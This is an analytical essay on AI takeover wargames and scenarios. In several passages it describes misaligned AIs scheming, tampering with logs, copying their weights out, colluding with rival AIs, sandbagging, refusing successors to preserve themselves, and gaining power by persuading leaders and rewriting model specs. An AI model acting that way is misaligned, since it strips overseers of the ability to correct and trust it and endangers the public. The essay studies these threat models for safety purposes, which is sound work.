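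The starter scenario is called *A Game Called Reality*. Its AI was built to play games and is now in an unfamiliar one, where it scores points for expressions of human happiness. *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, a call for playtesters, sets the scenario in a nursing home. The AI has noticed a huge game world outside but can't reach it, so it looks for a way onto the internet. The test sessions lasted three to four hours, with follow-up sessions a week later.

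This is a good first lesson in misalignment because the AI doesn't hate anybody. Its goal is to produce expressions of happiness, which usually accompany actual happiness but can occur without it. The players might start by arranging more visits from grandchildren and later realise that a drug that makes residents smile all day would score better.

The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) starts the scenario in "Stage 1: Confinement" and gives the AI physical, agentic and epistemic theory, but not digital theory, although many of its obstacles are digital. The players therefore can't declare that the AI hacks its way out, and have to look for indirect routes, perhaps through the staff or the building's equipment. This clear weakness also makes a superhuman mind much easier for people to portray.

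The scenario is for beginners and has a lighthearted tone. It rewards risks and outlandish plans, and setbacks teach the players something instead of punishing them. This makes the game more enjoyable but less reliable for estimating danger, since a real AI that tried an outlandish escape might well get caught. In the comments on *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, Kokotajlo says the game was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun", because it wouldn't be useful otherwise. He adds that the designers put some thought into realism, which he thinks makes the game more fun.

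The Treacherous Turn covers the AI's actions in far more detail than the AI Futures exercise does, but covers human responses in much less. A single game master has to play the nurses, the police and, in a longer campaign, perhaps whole governments, so these characters can't surprise the game master the way a dozen separate players could. The game is therefore better for finding possible takeover plans than for judging whether divided governments would stop them.

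It could also be an easy place to try a language model as an AI player. In 2023, a reader asked whether anyone had given GPT-4 the rules and had it play. Kokotajlo didn't know of anyone who had, but thought people definitely should. The model could take one theory while humans controlled the others, so the rest of the team could still reject a bad suggestion.

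## How do games represent rivalry and deals among AIs?

The reader who expected system prompts to supply most of an AI's goals also questioned the number of AIs in the 2026 AI Futures session. If goals come mainly from prompts, two copies with the same weights but different prompts are two separate AIs, equally clever and possibly with opposing goals. Companies already run thousands or millions of copies, so the reader expected a future with that many separate AIs. Even twenty would be a big simplification, and the session seemed to have between one and four.

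Someone involved in the game replied that it had been about as decentralised as the reader wanted, with thousands or millions of AI factions that were similar in ability but extremely unequal in size. The copies in OpenAI's data centres made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and a bit more than half at one point. These copies all had essentially the same system prompt, or perhaps a few variants that OpenAI had designed to work together towards its goals. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. So the world had roughly one to four AI factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble or raise warnings but had little power.

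If the reader is right that prompts determine what AIs want, it matters a lot who writes them. At one point in this game, one company wrote the prompts for about half of all AIs.

### Counting AI factions by size

A simple headcount gives an AI faction on somebody's laptop the same weight as one that runs on half the world's chips. A more useful measure is the effective number of factions,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

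where each *s* is one faction's compute share. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If four factions hold 25% each, N is exactly 4. If one holds 97% and three hold 1% each, N is about 1.06, because the three small ones hardly matter.

The reply gave only a total for the top five, so suppose their shares were 50%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%. The remaining 10% belongs to so many tiny factions that their squares add up to almost nothing. Then

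N = 1 / (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016) = 1 / 0.3052 ≈ 3.3

which fits the reply's "1-4 AI factions". The exact split makes little difference. As long as the largest faction has 50% and the top five have 90%, N has to be between about 2.4 and 3.4. At the start of the game, when the largest had only 20%, N would have been about 6 if the top five already held 90%. So OpenAI's growth roughly halved the number of AI factions that mattered.

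Now suppose that the largest bloc doesn't hold together, because its copies have prompts that set them against one another.

| The 50% bloc acts as | Effective number of factions |
|---|---|
| One faction | 3.3 |
| Two equal factions | 5.5 |
| Ten equal factions | 12.5 |
| Countless tiny factions | 18.1 |

Splitting the bloc into ten independent groups nearly quadruples N. Splitting it further can't raise N above about 18, because the 20% bloc is still intact. Every large bloc would have to split up for N to reach the thousands or millions that the reader expected.

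The two sides can therefore agree about weights, prompts and compute but still count different numbers of factions, because they disagree about whether the copies in one owner's data centres act together.

Copies of the same AI might not act together, most obviously because customers give their copies their own instructions. In AI Futures Project's written scenario about rival AIs, only 13% of the world's AI compute serves outside users. If every bloc in the example gave 13% of its compute to customers, and all of the customers' copies acted independently, N would rise only from 3.3 to 4.3. In one phase of the 2026 session, the public had no access to the best model, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's compute was far ahead of the others. In another phase, the public had access to frontier AIs. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, though they might have if there had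 been a pause.

Compute shares can also change suddenly. During the session, missile strikes destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories much more important. If Taiwan made enough chips each month to add 2% to the world's stock, and strikes destroyed 80% of that stock, the same monthly output would add 10% to what was left. A small faction with first claim on new chips could overtake a large one within a few months, so a facilitator who tracks compute shares should also track who gets the new supply.

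### Do copies act together?

Kokotajlo usually counts AIs by model. In an interview with Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. That gives one to fifteen AIs, and he concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Counting this way makes sense if all the copies of an AI have the same goals.

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals*, a LessWrong post, gives some reason to doubt that copies of a model will always act together. It argues that an AI's behaviour depends partly on goals it states explicitly and partly on goals implicit in its structure, and that the implicit goals are sure to win only in a very broad sense. Two copies of a model could then try hard to win for opposite sides of a lawsuit, but they might cooperate if their developer planned to delete the model. If so, who belongs to a faction depends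 on the issue, and a game can represent this by letting copies compete over their owners' business but act together when somebody threatens the model's weights.

Some evidence now comes from a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This suggests that AI copies can form a faction their owner never intended, even if most copies stay out of it.

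A designer could imitate this with a faction that starts as a small part of one company's AIs and has to recruit the rest. The company's player would see the total number of copies but not how many had joined.

It also matters how many people play the AIs. In the 2026 session, one person played the copies on both sides of a conflict. That works for a fight, but one person can't really bargain with themselves because they know what each side is hiding and how little it would accept. Adler's game was better suited to deals because a second player controlled the AI that China held. A designer who wants to see whether AIs would cooperate against humans needs at least two people playing AIs and a private place for them to talk.

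### A story about rival AIs

A group running such a game can take its opening situation from *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the scenario that supplied the 13% figure. It differs from AI 2027 in two main ways. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when humans decide to shut it down. Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's meek end in the slowdown version of AI 2027 was a flaw.

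As in AI 2027, China soon steals a model from OpenBrain, and DeepCent turns it into Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph then let their models reason in a form that people can't read, which makes them more capable but harder to check. Elaris waits until it thinks it can do this safely, and its model Elara-3 turns out mostly aligned. Meanwhile, a NeuroMorph model that is updating hospital software removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The deaths make the public and the government far more alert than they are in AI 2027.

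By September, Agent-4 is scheming as it does in AI 2027, but here it makes plans in case OpenBrain catches it. It could copy its weights to outside computers, but then it would have little compute, no alibi and no powerful allies. So it secretly helps the next Chinese theft succeed.

DeepCent gives the stolen weights to Deep-1 to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and in October it and Agent-4 agree to something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. In America, someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, and NeuroMorph joins Elaris. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down. DeepCent freezes its copies as well. It loses little by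 doing so, because Deep-1, which it renames Deep-2, has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as capable. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends its weights to computers around the world.

In November, the President moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. Agent-4 publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance and offering to help them catch up. The US counters by setting aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and start using Agent-4. It gains control of weapons there, sometimes with permission and sometimes by hacking, while Deep-2 does the same in China. But the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and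 expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves.

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 persuades the US to seek a deal. The US retaliates against Iran but goes no further, so the world war that might have given Agent-4 and Deep-2 their chance looks unlikely. They contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25% for the US and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts.

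Other countries hear only about an arms control treaty that stops AI development. The three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty, and secretly build the division of space into its goals. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. In later decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 collect their shares, and humanity loses three-quarters of what it might have had.

The author chose to have copies of Agent-4 act together. A dozen governments run it and can give it whatever instructions they like, but all the copies keep the same goals because he assumes Agent-4 has perfected a way to protect them from change. Someone who agreed with the critical reader would write November differently. India and Pakistan both use Agent-4, and in that version each government might end up with a copy that sincerely worked for it, so the two copies could be enemies.

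Kokotajlo thought that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic. He took it seriously anyway, because similar things happen quite often in the exercises he runs.

### What each AI can demand

In a negotiation, much depends on what each side gets if talks fail. Readers of the scenario asked why Deep-1 agrees to a full merger so quickly, when it could use Agent-4 a little at first and adjust as it learned how useful Agent-4 was. The scenario's author replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that Agent-4 doesn't allow this, and that Deep-1 must cooperate fully at once or get no help.

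This works because Agent-4 can still escape to other computers if DeepCent won't host it. Deep-1 has worse alternatives. It could try to extract ideas from Agent-4's weights, but this would be slow, and importing large parts of Agent-4's abilities might change Deep-1's own goals. It could also put copies of Agent-4 to work as researchers, but they would realise what was happening and deliberately underperform. If Deep-1 does nothing, an American AI with more compute will almost certainly overtake it.

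One reader thought the stronger Agent-4 would take over the merged operation. The author answered that DeepCent's staff still controlled the servers and trusted Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably get Agent-4 shut down. He conceded that a slower, phased merger would have been more rational, and that he was unsure about the game theory. Similarly, Deep-2 later gets twice as much of space as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of China's leaders, who are much more powerful than any government using Agent-4.

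The final deal with Elara-3 is harder to explain. Count all of space as 100 and use the AIs' own estimate of a 10% chance of winning a war. For two AIs that care only about the average result, fighting is worth

0.1 × 100 = 10

so they should accept any share above 10%. The American side wins the other 90% of the time. If it also cared only about the average result, and a war did no damage, it would insist on at least 90%. There would then be no deal that both sides preferred to war.

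A deal is possible because people dislike war and large gambles. Suppose Americans think that owning a quarter of space is 90% as good as owning all of it. They should then be barely willing to accept a quarter rather than fight, even if the war itself did no harm. This preference is understandable because a quarter of the universe is more than anyone could use for a very long time, and a lost war could mean losing Earth too.

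But under these assumptions, any deal that gives the two misaligned AIs between 10% and 75% is better for both sides than war, and they get the full 75%. The author attributes this to Elara-3's aversion to risk and bloodshed, which the other AIs know about. They also have less to fear from a war, since they expect to become irrelevant if they wait. That explains why they get more than 10%, but a stubborn American player would probably offer 15% and see what happened. If the AIs believed the offer was final, they should take it.

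One reader thought the author had paid too little attention to attacks on chip factories. The author replied that cyberattacks on chips would achieve more with less backlash, and that in a longer draft he had estimated they would slow AI progress by about 10%. The reader expected a much longer delay. If the reader is right, the weaker AIs could threaten sabotage more believably than a war they would probably lose, because they could carry out the sabotage and survive to negotiate.

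### Keeping a deal

Even a deal that benefits both sides may collapse if one side can gain by breaking it. The table below gives invented payoffs for one side, and the other side's are the same.

| | Other side keeps the deal | Other side breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the deal** | 3 | 0 |
| **You break it** | 5 | 1 |

As in the race between two AI companies in the first section, each side does better by breaking the deal, so both break it and each gets 1 instead of 3.

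Agent-4 and Deep-2 avoid this problem because neither can seize power alone. Betraying a loyal partner might bring a payoff of 2 instead of 5, so each AI should keep the deal as long as it expects the other to do so. The deal stops working as soon as one of them becomes strong enough to win without help.

The December deal can't rely on mutual need because Elara-3 may soon be able to defeat the other two AIs easily. It needs inspection instead. Say the other side detects a violation in time to respond with probability *q*. The side that breaks the deal then gets 1 if the other side detects it and 5 if it doesn't, so the average payoff from breaking it is

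5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q

Keeping the deal pays 3, so inspections have to catch violations at least half of the time. But superintelligence might be a much bigger prize than 5. If undetected cheating pays 21, inspections have to work 90% of the time, and if it pays 201, they have to work 99% of the time. In general, with *T* for successful cheating, *R* for a deal that both sides keep and *P* for open conflict, the requirement is

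q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

so verification has to be almost perfect when one successful violation would win everything.

In the painful first months of the treaty, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use them to train a new model. This makes cheating easier to spot and less rewarding. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden compute below 5% of the world's total. If that total includes the idle data centres, there could be half as much hidden compute as there is running legally, and the hidden chips would still have their cables.

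The two sides also have to check different things. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, while a biological weapons laboratory can be small. The US therefore needs mass surveillance to find out whether Agent-4 is still building up its arsenal. Before the treaty, the American offer to other countries relied on inspectors recognising Agent-4 by a kind of fingerprint in the model. The author says it is very uncertain whether this would work against an AI that was trying to defeat it.

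Consensus-1 is supposed to make these measures unnecessary. The author compares it to a government, which people obey partly so that it can stop their neighbours from robbing them. If Consensus-1 controls most of the world's chips and always punishes violations, the parties no longer gain by cheating. But they then have to trust it. The three AIs mostly do because they designed it, though even they aren't entirely sure it has the goals they intended. Many human leaders trust it too, and it eventually betrays them.

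A reader of the LessWrong copy of AI Futures Project's scenario asked what "ownership" of a quarter of space would mean, since present ways of controlling resources probably wouldn't survive such rapid growth. A commenter replied that it means being able to decide how something is used and to deter others from using it. Consensus-1 would provide the deterrence with a robotic police force. This is a good definition, but it means the shares last only as long as Consensus-1 is stronger than the AIs it polices. The commenter also expects Agent-4 and Deep-2 to build their own chip factories once they have permission, which would make them harder to police.

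### Proving strength without losing it

Another reader pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have the terrible weapons they have been trying to hide. Elara-3 may think they are bluffing if they reveal too little, but it may learn how to stop them if they reveal too much.

The author agreed that this would be a serious problem if the AIs planned to keep building up their forces after a refusal. But they plan to attack at once if there is no deal, so Elara-3 wouldn't have time to disarm them. They would still prefer not to warn it, but they accept the risk because they would probably lose a war and badly want a deal.

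This works for the negotiation but not for the period after it. Manufacturing enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, the AIs keep their takeover plan ready in case the treaty fails, and the US conducts a massive surveillance campaign against weapons it now knows about. If the US finds most of them by the summer, it has little reason left to give away three-quarters of space. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would foresee this and probably demand something in advance. The treaty does give them some protection, because it also stops Elara-3 from becoming more capable.

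A game can easily hide this problem. If an AI player claims to control a country's missiles, the American player will naturally ask the facilitator whether it is true. A facilitator who answers gives both sides a perfectly reliable source, which the real parties wouldn't have. It would be better for the facilitator to ask the AI player what evidence they are willing to show, then tell the other player only what that evidence would reveal. An AI that proves its access by switching off one radar station, for example, also shows the Americans which system to repair.

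### Why would other governments sign?

The same reader asked why other countries would join the treaty. Those countries know nothing about the division of space, so they should wonder why the US is giving up its lead. They might guess that Elara-3 is misaligned and that the US wants time to fix it. They would also have reason to doubt that anyone will enforce the treaty.

In the scenario, other governments would be suspicious of the treaty but would sign it anyway. Without it, they either become powerless when America gets superintelligence or fight a war that nobody wants. They also know that Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty, since the only secret part is the division of space. All the leading AIs, which are superhuman at persuasion, are also working together to get them to sign.

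The argument from weakness is fairly convincing for a country with little compute, but less so for China, which has nuclear weapons and one of the best AIs in the world. China's leaders sign mainly because they rely on advice from Deep-2, which has already betrayed them. So this part of the story depends heavily on superhuman persuasion, and if that persuasion is strong enough, it can explain any government signing any deal.

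The author says he tried one version of the ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and doesn't know whether he returned to it because the situation leads there or because he couldn't think of anything else. He thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse and lead to world war, but he had it hold largely because that was easier to model.

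A group could test the treaty signing by giving China's player only the public terms and having the AI player argue for them. If China's player signs, the story doesn't need superhuman persuasion at this point. If China's player refuses, the facilitator has to decide whether a much more persuasive AI could have changed that player's mind. In the story, the author made that decision himself.

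## What happened when an AI player sat at the table?

Players have described only a few AI Futures sessions in any detail, although AI Futures Project drew on about 25 for AI 2027 alone. Those sessions were probably stranger than average, since people are more likely to write about a surprising game. The accounts are still useful because the players explain how power changed hands as well as who ended up with it.

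### The Curve, November 2024

Two groups played an early version of the exercise, set in 2026, at The Curve, a conference meant to bring together people who disagree about AI. Each group had its own AI player. In one group, the researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs, and another participant ran OpenAI as they thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would.

OpenAI's player took the alignment team's warnings seriously and gave the team whatever it insisted on, but did no more because Altman probably wouldn't have. The player thought even this gave Altman the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI tried to raise its worries with the President, who was busy with geopolitics and never responded. The United States later combined its AI work in a single project, and a die roll decided who would control it. Altman lost, so his player spent the rest of the game as Elon Musk. The player for NATO and other American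 allies kept pointing out how irrelevant those countries had made themselves, which became a running joke.

The game ended well, but mostly by luck. A dice roll had given the AIs almost ideal values, labelled "true morality" in the game. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but OpenAI's player thought it was too loose to work and that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one. The player also thought AIs in such a situation were far more likely to be misaligned than to have the values the dice gave them. So the game is poor evidence that companies behaving this way would be safe.

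The player did take a less obvious lesson from it. If AIs might turn out well without heroic efforts, people also have to avoid ruining a situation that would have ended well, for example by starting a war over an AI that was going to help them. The importance of this lesson depends on how often AIs turn out well by default, which playing the game can't show because the goal draw assumes it. A reader added that players who can no longer win could still try to lose less badly, perhaps by stopping AIs that are spiteful or likely to fight other AIs, but admitted that it may be impossible to tell which defeats are worse.

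OpenAI's player wanted to watch national security professionals play. The player had heard that the game was hopeful in important ways the one time such people played it.

### Adler's AI and the next model

Adler subtitled his account "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". The organisers wanted his group to explore endings other than the two in AI 2027, and the players hoped to reach a peaceful one.

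His AI valued its own survival above humanity's good and was getting better at training its successors, so it had a stake in the answer when other characters asked it what to do about superintelligence. A company that trains a better model usually stops running the old one. An AI that puts its survival first could therefore argue against building the next model and sound cautious, or offer to build it and secretly make it loyal to the old one. Either way, it would look helpful, and the humans would have to judge its advice without knowing what it wanted.

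Other AI players have taken the first option much further. In one AI Futures session, the AIs were all misaligned and basically refused to improve themselves into superintelligences because they didn't think they could control the result, the same problem their human developers had.

A simple calculation shows when refusing makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a successor would share the AI's goals, and *s* the chance that the AI gets what it wants if nobody builds one. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds one anyway, in which case the AI gets nothing. Refusing then succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *r*), so the AI should build a successor only if

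p > s(1 − r)

With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, an AI should refuse if it has no rivals, but build once the chance of a rival going ahead rises above 40%. The refusal in that session was easier to sustain because all the AIs had the same fear. An AI surrounded by reckless competitors could race for the same reasons companies do.

Readers who discussed the session disagreed about whether real AIs would refuse. One pointed out that training would favour AIs that believe whatever makes them productive, including that their methods for controlling a successor will probably work. Another answered that smarter AIs would see the danger more clearly, while humans would stay as uncertain as before. A third thought the argument works only if alignment is nearly impossible. If alignment is just beyond human ability, a slightly smarter AI might solve it, raising *p*, and then go ahead. But that AI would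 first have to work on alignment when its company had told it to work on capabilities, so the race would still slow down for a while.

Refusing to work can also bring an AI political power. In another session, apparently the one with the optimistic mix of goals described earlier, the Trump administration had taken over the leading American company. The American AI refused to do any more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The United States was racing China and needed the research, so the AI could make demands without threatening anyone. A President could reasonably see that as a coup, however good the AI's intentions were.

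The aligned AI kept announcing that it was sandbagging, which horrified the other players, who assumed its motive was worse than it was. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI. The humans had no way to distinguish this from a misaligned AI refusing to build a rival.

### Two attempts at a pause

One participant has described two AI Futures games in which somebody tried to stop the race. In the first, the American government was more competent and far more worried about AI than players usually expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

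The set-up resembled "Plan A", which AI 2040 recommends. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI 2040 assumes the government follows its authors' advice. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

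The same objection applies to the game. Its easy win suggests that a determined American government could arrange a pause, but it is no evidence of how likely such a government is, and little evidence of how long the pause would last. A 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year if it stays constant, so the agreement would survive about 94% of games that covered only the first year. A group could play several such games and conclude that the agreement was solid.

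In the second game, which the players called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent actor instead. This was the 2026 session with the power-seeking AI described earlier. China considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as players expected, and the AIs won easily.

The difference between the two games may come partly from the AI's goals, and not only from which government wanted the pause. The AI player draws those goals afresh for each game, and the participant gave them only for the second. A milder AI in the first game would also have made the humans' job easier.

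### Why China had so little to offer

In the game with the American-led pause, the United States could always fall back on racing. It would probably beat China, though it would have to accept some risk of an AI takeover. China's alternative was much worse, so it would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even a trading partner like Brazil wouldn't support it, for fear of opposing the United States.

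In "Optimal China", the country that wanted a pause also had less compute and fewer allies. It could do better safety work than the Americans and put all its resources into closing the compute gap, but neither would stop an American company that was ahead and didn't care about takeover risk.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose American leaders think they would have a 90% chance of beating China in a race. They also think a pause would cost 10% of the future's value, through delay and the risk that China cheats. Let *t* be the chance, in their opinion, that racing ends in an AI takeover, and assume that a pause would prevent one. Racing is then worth 0.9(1 − *t*) to them, and a share *x* of the future after a pause is worth 0.9*x*. They should accept a pause only if

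x ≥ 1 − t

Leaders who see no takeover risk will demand everything, while those who put the risk at 50% will settle for half. If China would accept a 30% share, a deal is possible only if American leaders believe takeover is at least 30% likely.

China's own estimate of the risk doesn't appear in that condition. It affects the least China would accept, but that minimum can't be very low if China also rules out American dominance. Good Chinese safety research doesn't help much either. If China shares it, racing becomes safer, so *t* falls and the Americans demand more.

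China therefore has to change what American leaders believe or what they expect from a race. It might change their beliefs by showing them convincing evidence of a misaligned model, but the American companies' own tests had missed the problem in this game. It could change their expectations by credibly threatening to reduce the American chance of winning from 90% to 60%. Even leaders who saw no takeover risk should then accept two-thirds of the future, because 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

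Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again with China pushing much harder for a deal early on. The game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which isn't long enough to build chip factories or win over dozens of governments, and China's bargaining position gets worse each month that the American lead grows. Still, a bolder China might have helped the AIs, since they used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

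The participant's conclusion that China would struggle depends partly on the leading company not caring about takeover. Kokotajlo has since become a little more hopeful about this. In the interview he mentioned a petition from 1,000 AI company employees calling for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate with other governments. According to him, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He also regrets that nothing important happens in Plan A until America and China reach an agreement. He now thinks serious American regulation is easier to achieve first and would make an agreement with China more likely. Such regulation would have helped the Chinese player in "Optimal China".

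### Power without a fight

OpenAI's player at The Curve concluded that leaders will all end up delegating decisions to AIs, and that the AIs only have to appear helpful and aligned. A leader who refuses will lose to one who doesn't, unless everyone can somehow agree to hold back.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 important decisions to make each week, and its chief executive can spend 40 hours on them. At ten minutes each, the executive gets through 240. A rival who lets an AI decide gets through all 1,000. To keep up, the executive has to spend less than two and a half minutes on each decision, which makes approval mostly a formality. This can happen without any deception, even if the executive knows that the AI could be misaligned.

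With delegation like this, the outcome depends almost entirely on the goals drawn for the AI. Delegation also explains why the pause mattered so much in the American-led game, since an agreement that binds every company stops any rival from delegating first.

In "Optimal China", the same competitive pressure gave everyone important an AI adviser, so the AIs could take over by persuasion very early in the game. The advisers exploited quarrels. Suppose one model advises both sides of a dispute over a company. It can truthfully tell each side that the other is preparing to cut off its access to the servers, and recommend giving the AI more control over the servers as a precaution. If both sides agree, the AI gains control whichever side wins.

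The advisers could also get humans to rewrite the model spec so that the AI could take power without disobeying anyone. Safety tests for outrageous behaviour will miss this, because each step is ordinary advice that a human chose to follow.

When a power struggle inside an AI company depends on who controls the computers and the system prompt, as it did in this game, guards and data-centre engineers matter in a way they don't in most company disputes. A chief executive can win a board vote and still lose the struggle if the other side controls the building and has the password.

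Whether the AI or a person ends up in charge depends a great deal on how obedient the AI is. *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, is billed as explaining why so many of these games end with one person taking over the world. He told Lawfare that a chief executive with perfectly obedient superintelligences might be able to control the American government like a puppet, which suggests one way this could happen. He ranks such concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control and ahead of a third world war. So a group that draws an obedient AI avoids loss of control but faces a greater risk of concentrated power.

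### Could an AI adviser really be that persuasive?

The participant thought real AIs might turn out to be less persuasive than the ones in these games. If so, the easy AI victory in "Optimal China" is much weaker evidence that real AIs would win so easily.

Some people at The Curve thought that the best humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. OpenAI's player found this absurd, arguing that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add unlimited time to think, far more knowledge and practice conversations with simulated people, and that it would never lose its temper. This is a good argument that better persuasion is possible, but it doesn't show when AIs will achieve it or how much better they will be.

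*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on current AIs from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

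The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance of winning. They selected the best lay persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours on average. The top prize was £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement | AI's lead |
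|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost, and none of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

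The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate some of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants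 were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

This gives the games some support, though it suggests duller persuasion than players may imagine. The AI didn't need deep insight into its listener. A President who reads one-page summaries would keep some protection unless the AI got to write more, so a rule that advisers must be brief might be surprisingly useful. But an AI under those limits still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and it could advise the President, the generals and the company's board at the same time.

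Modest differences in persuasion can also grow when a group decides by majority. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. If all seven members of a committee opposed a change to a model spec, and each independently had a 48% chance of switching sides, the change would pass about 46% of the time. With a 30% chance each, it would pass only about 13% of the time. Real committee members would talk to one another, and they would know much more about a spec than most survey participants know about British policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

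The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore wouldn't keep a President loyal to an AI's plan for long.

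An AI adviser, however, can speak to the President every day, and each effect needs to last only until the President signs something. The researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also warn that people outside a paid study rarely spend 14 minutes reading an AI's arguments, but a leader who depends on an AI adviser will do so willingly. In this respect, the setting in the games is more favourable to the AI than the one in the experiments.

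Other differences favour the humans. The persuaders and their listeners were strangers, and a chief of staff whom the President has trusted for twenty years may be much harder to beat. The debaters couldn't call the President or meet in person. The stakes were a £1 bonus, far less than control of a data centre. In a game, other players also have reasons to warn the President about the AI, whereas nobody in the experiments was arguing for the other side.

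## What have games without an AI player found?

Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI exercises have no AI player. AI is a technology that players race to build in Intelligence Rising, and part of a crisis that officials have to handle in RAND's exercises. Their organisers have published findings from many sessions, whereas most accounts of AI Futures games cover a single session.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

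Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. All teams commit to their moves before learning the others'. Each team chooses two actions per turn and divides its research capacity among AI projects.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on others. In the online version, the tree has one lane for language and models of the world, and another for AIs that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Such AI can be an agent that pursues goals or a collection of specialised AI services.

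New AI products also create "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower the global stability score if nobody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Every second turn, a dice roll adjusted for things like unemployment and foreign interference decides the American election.

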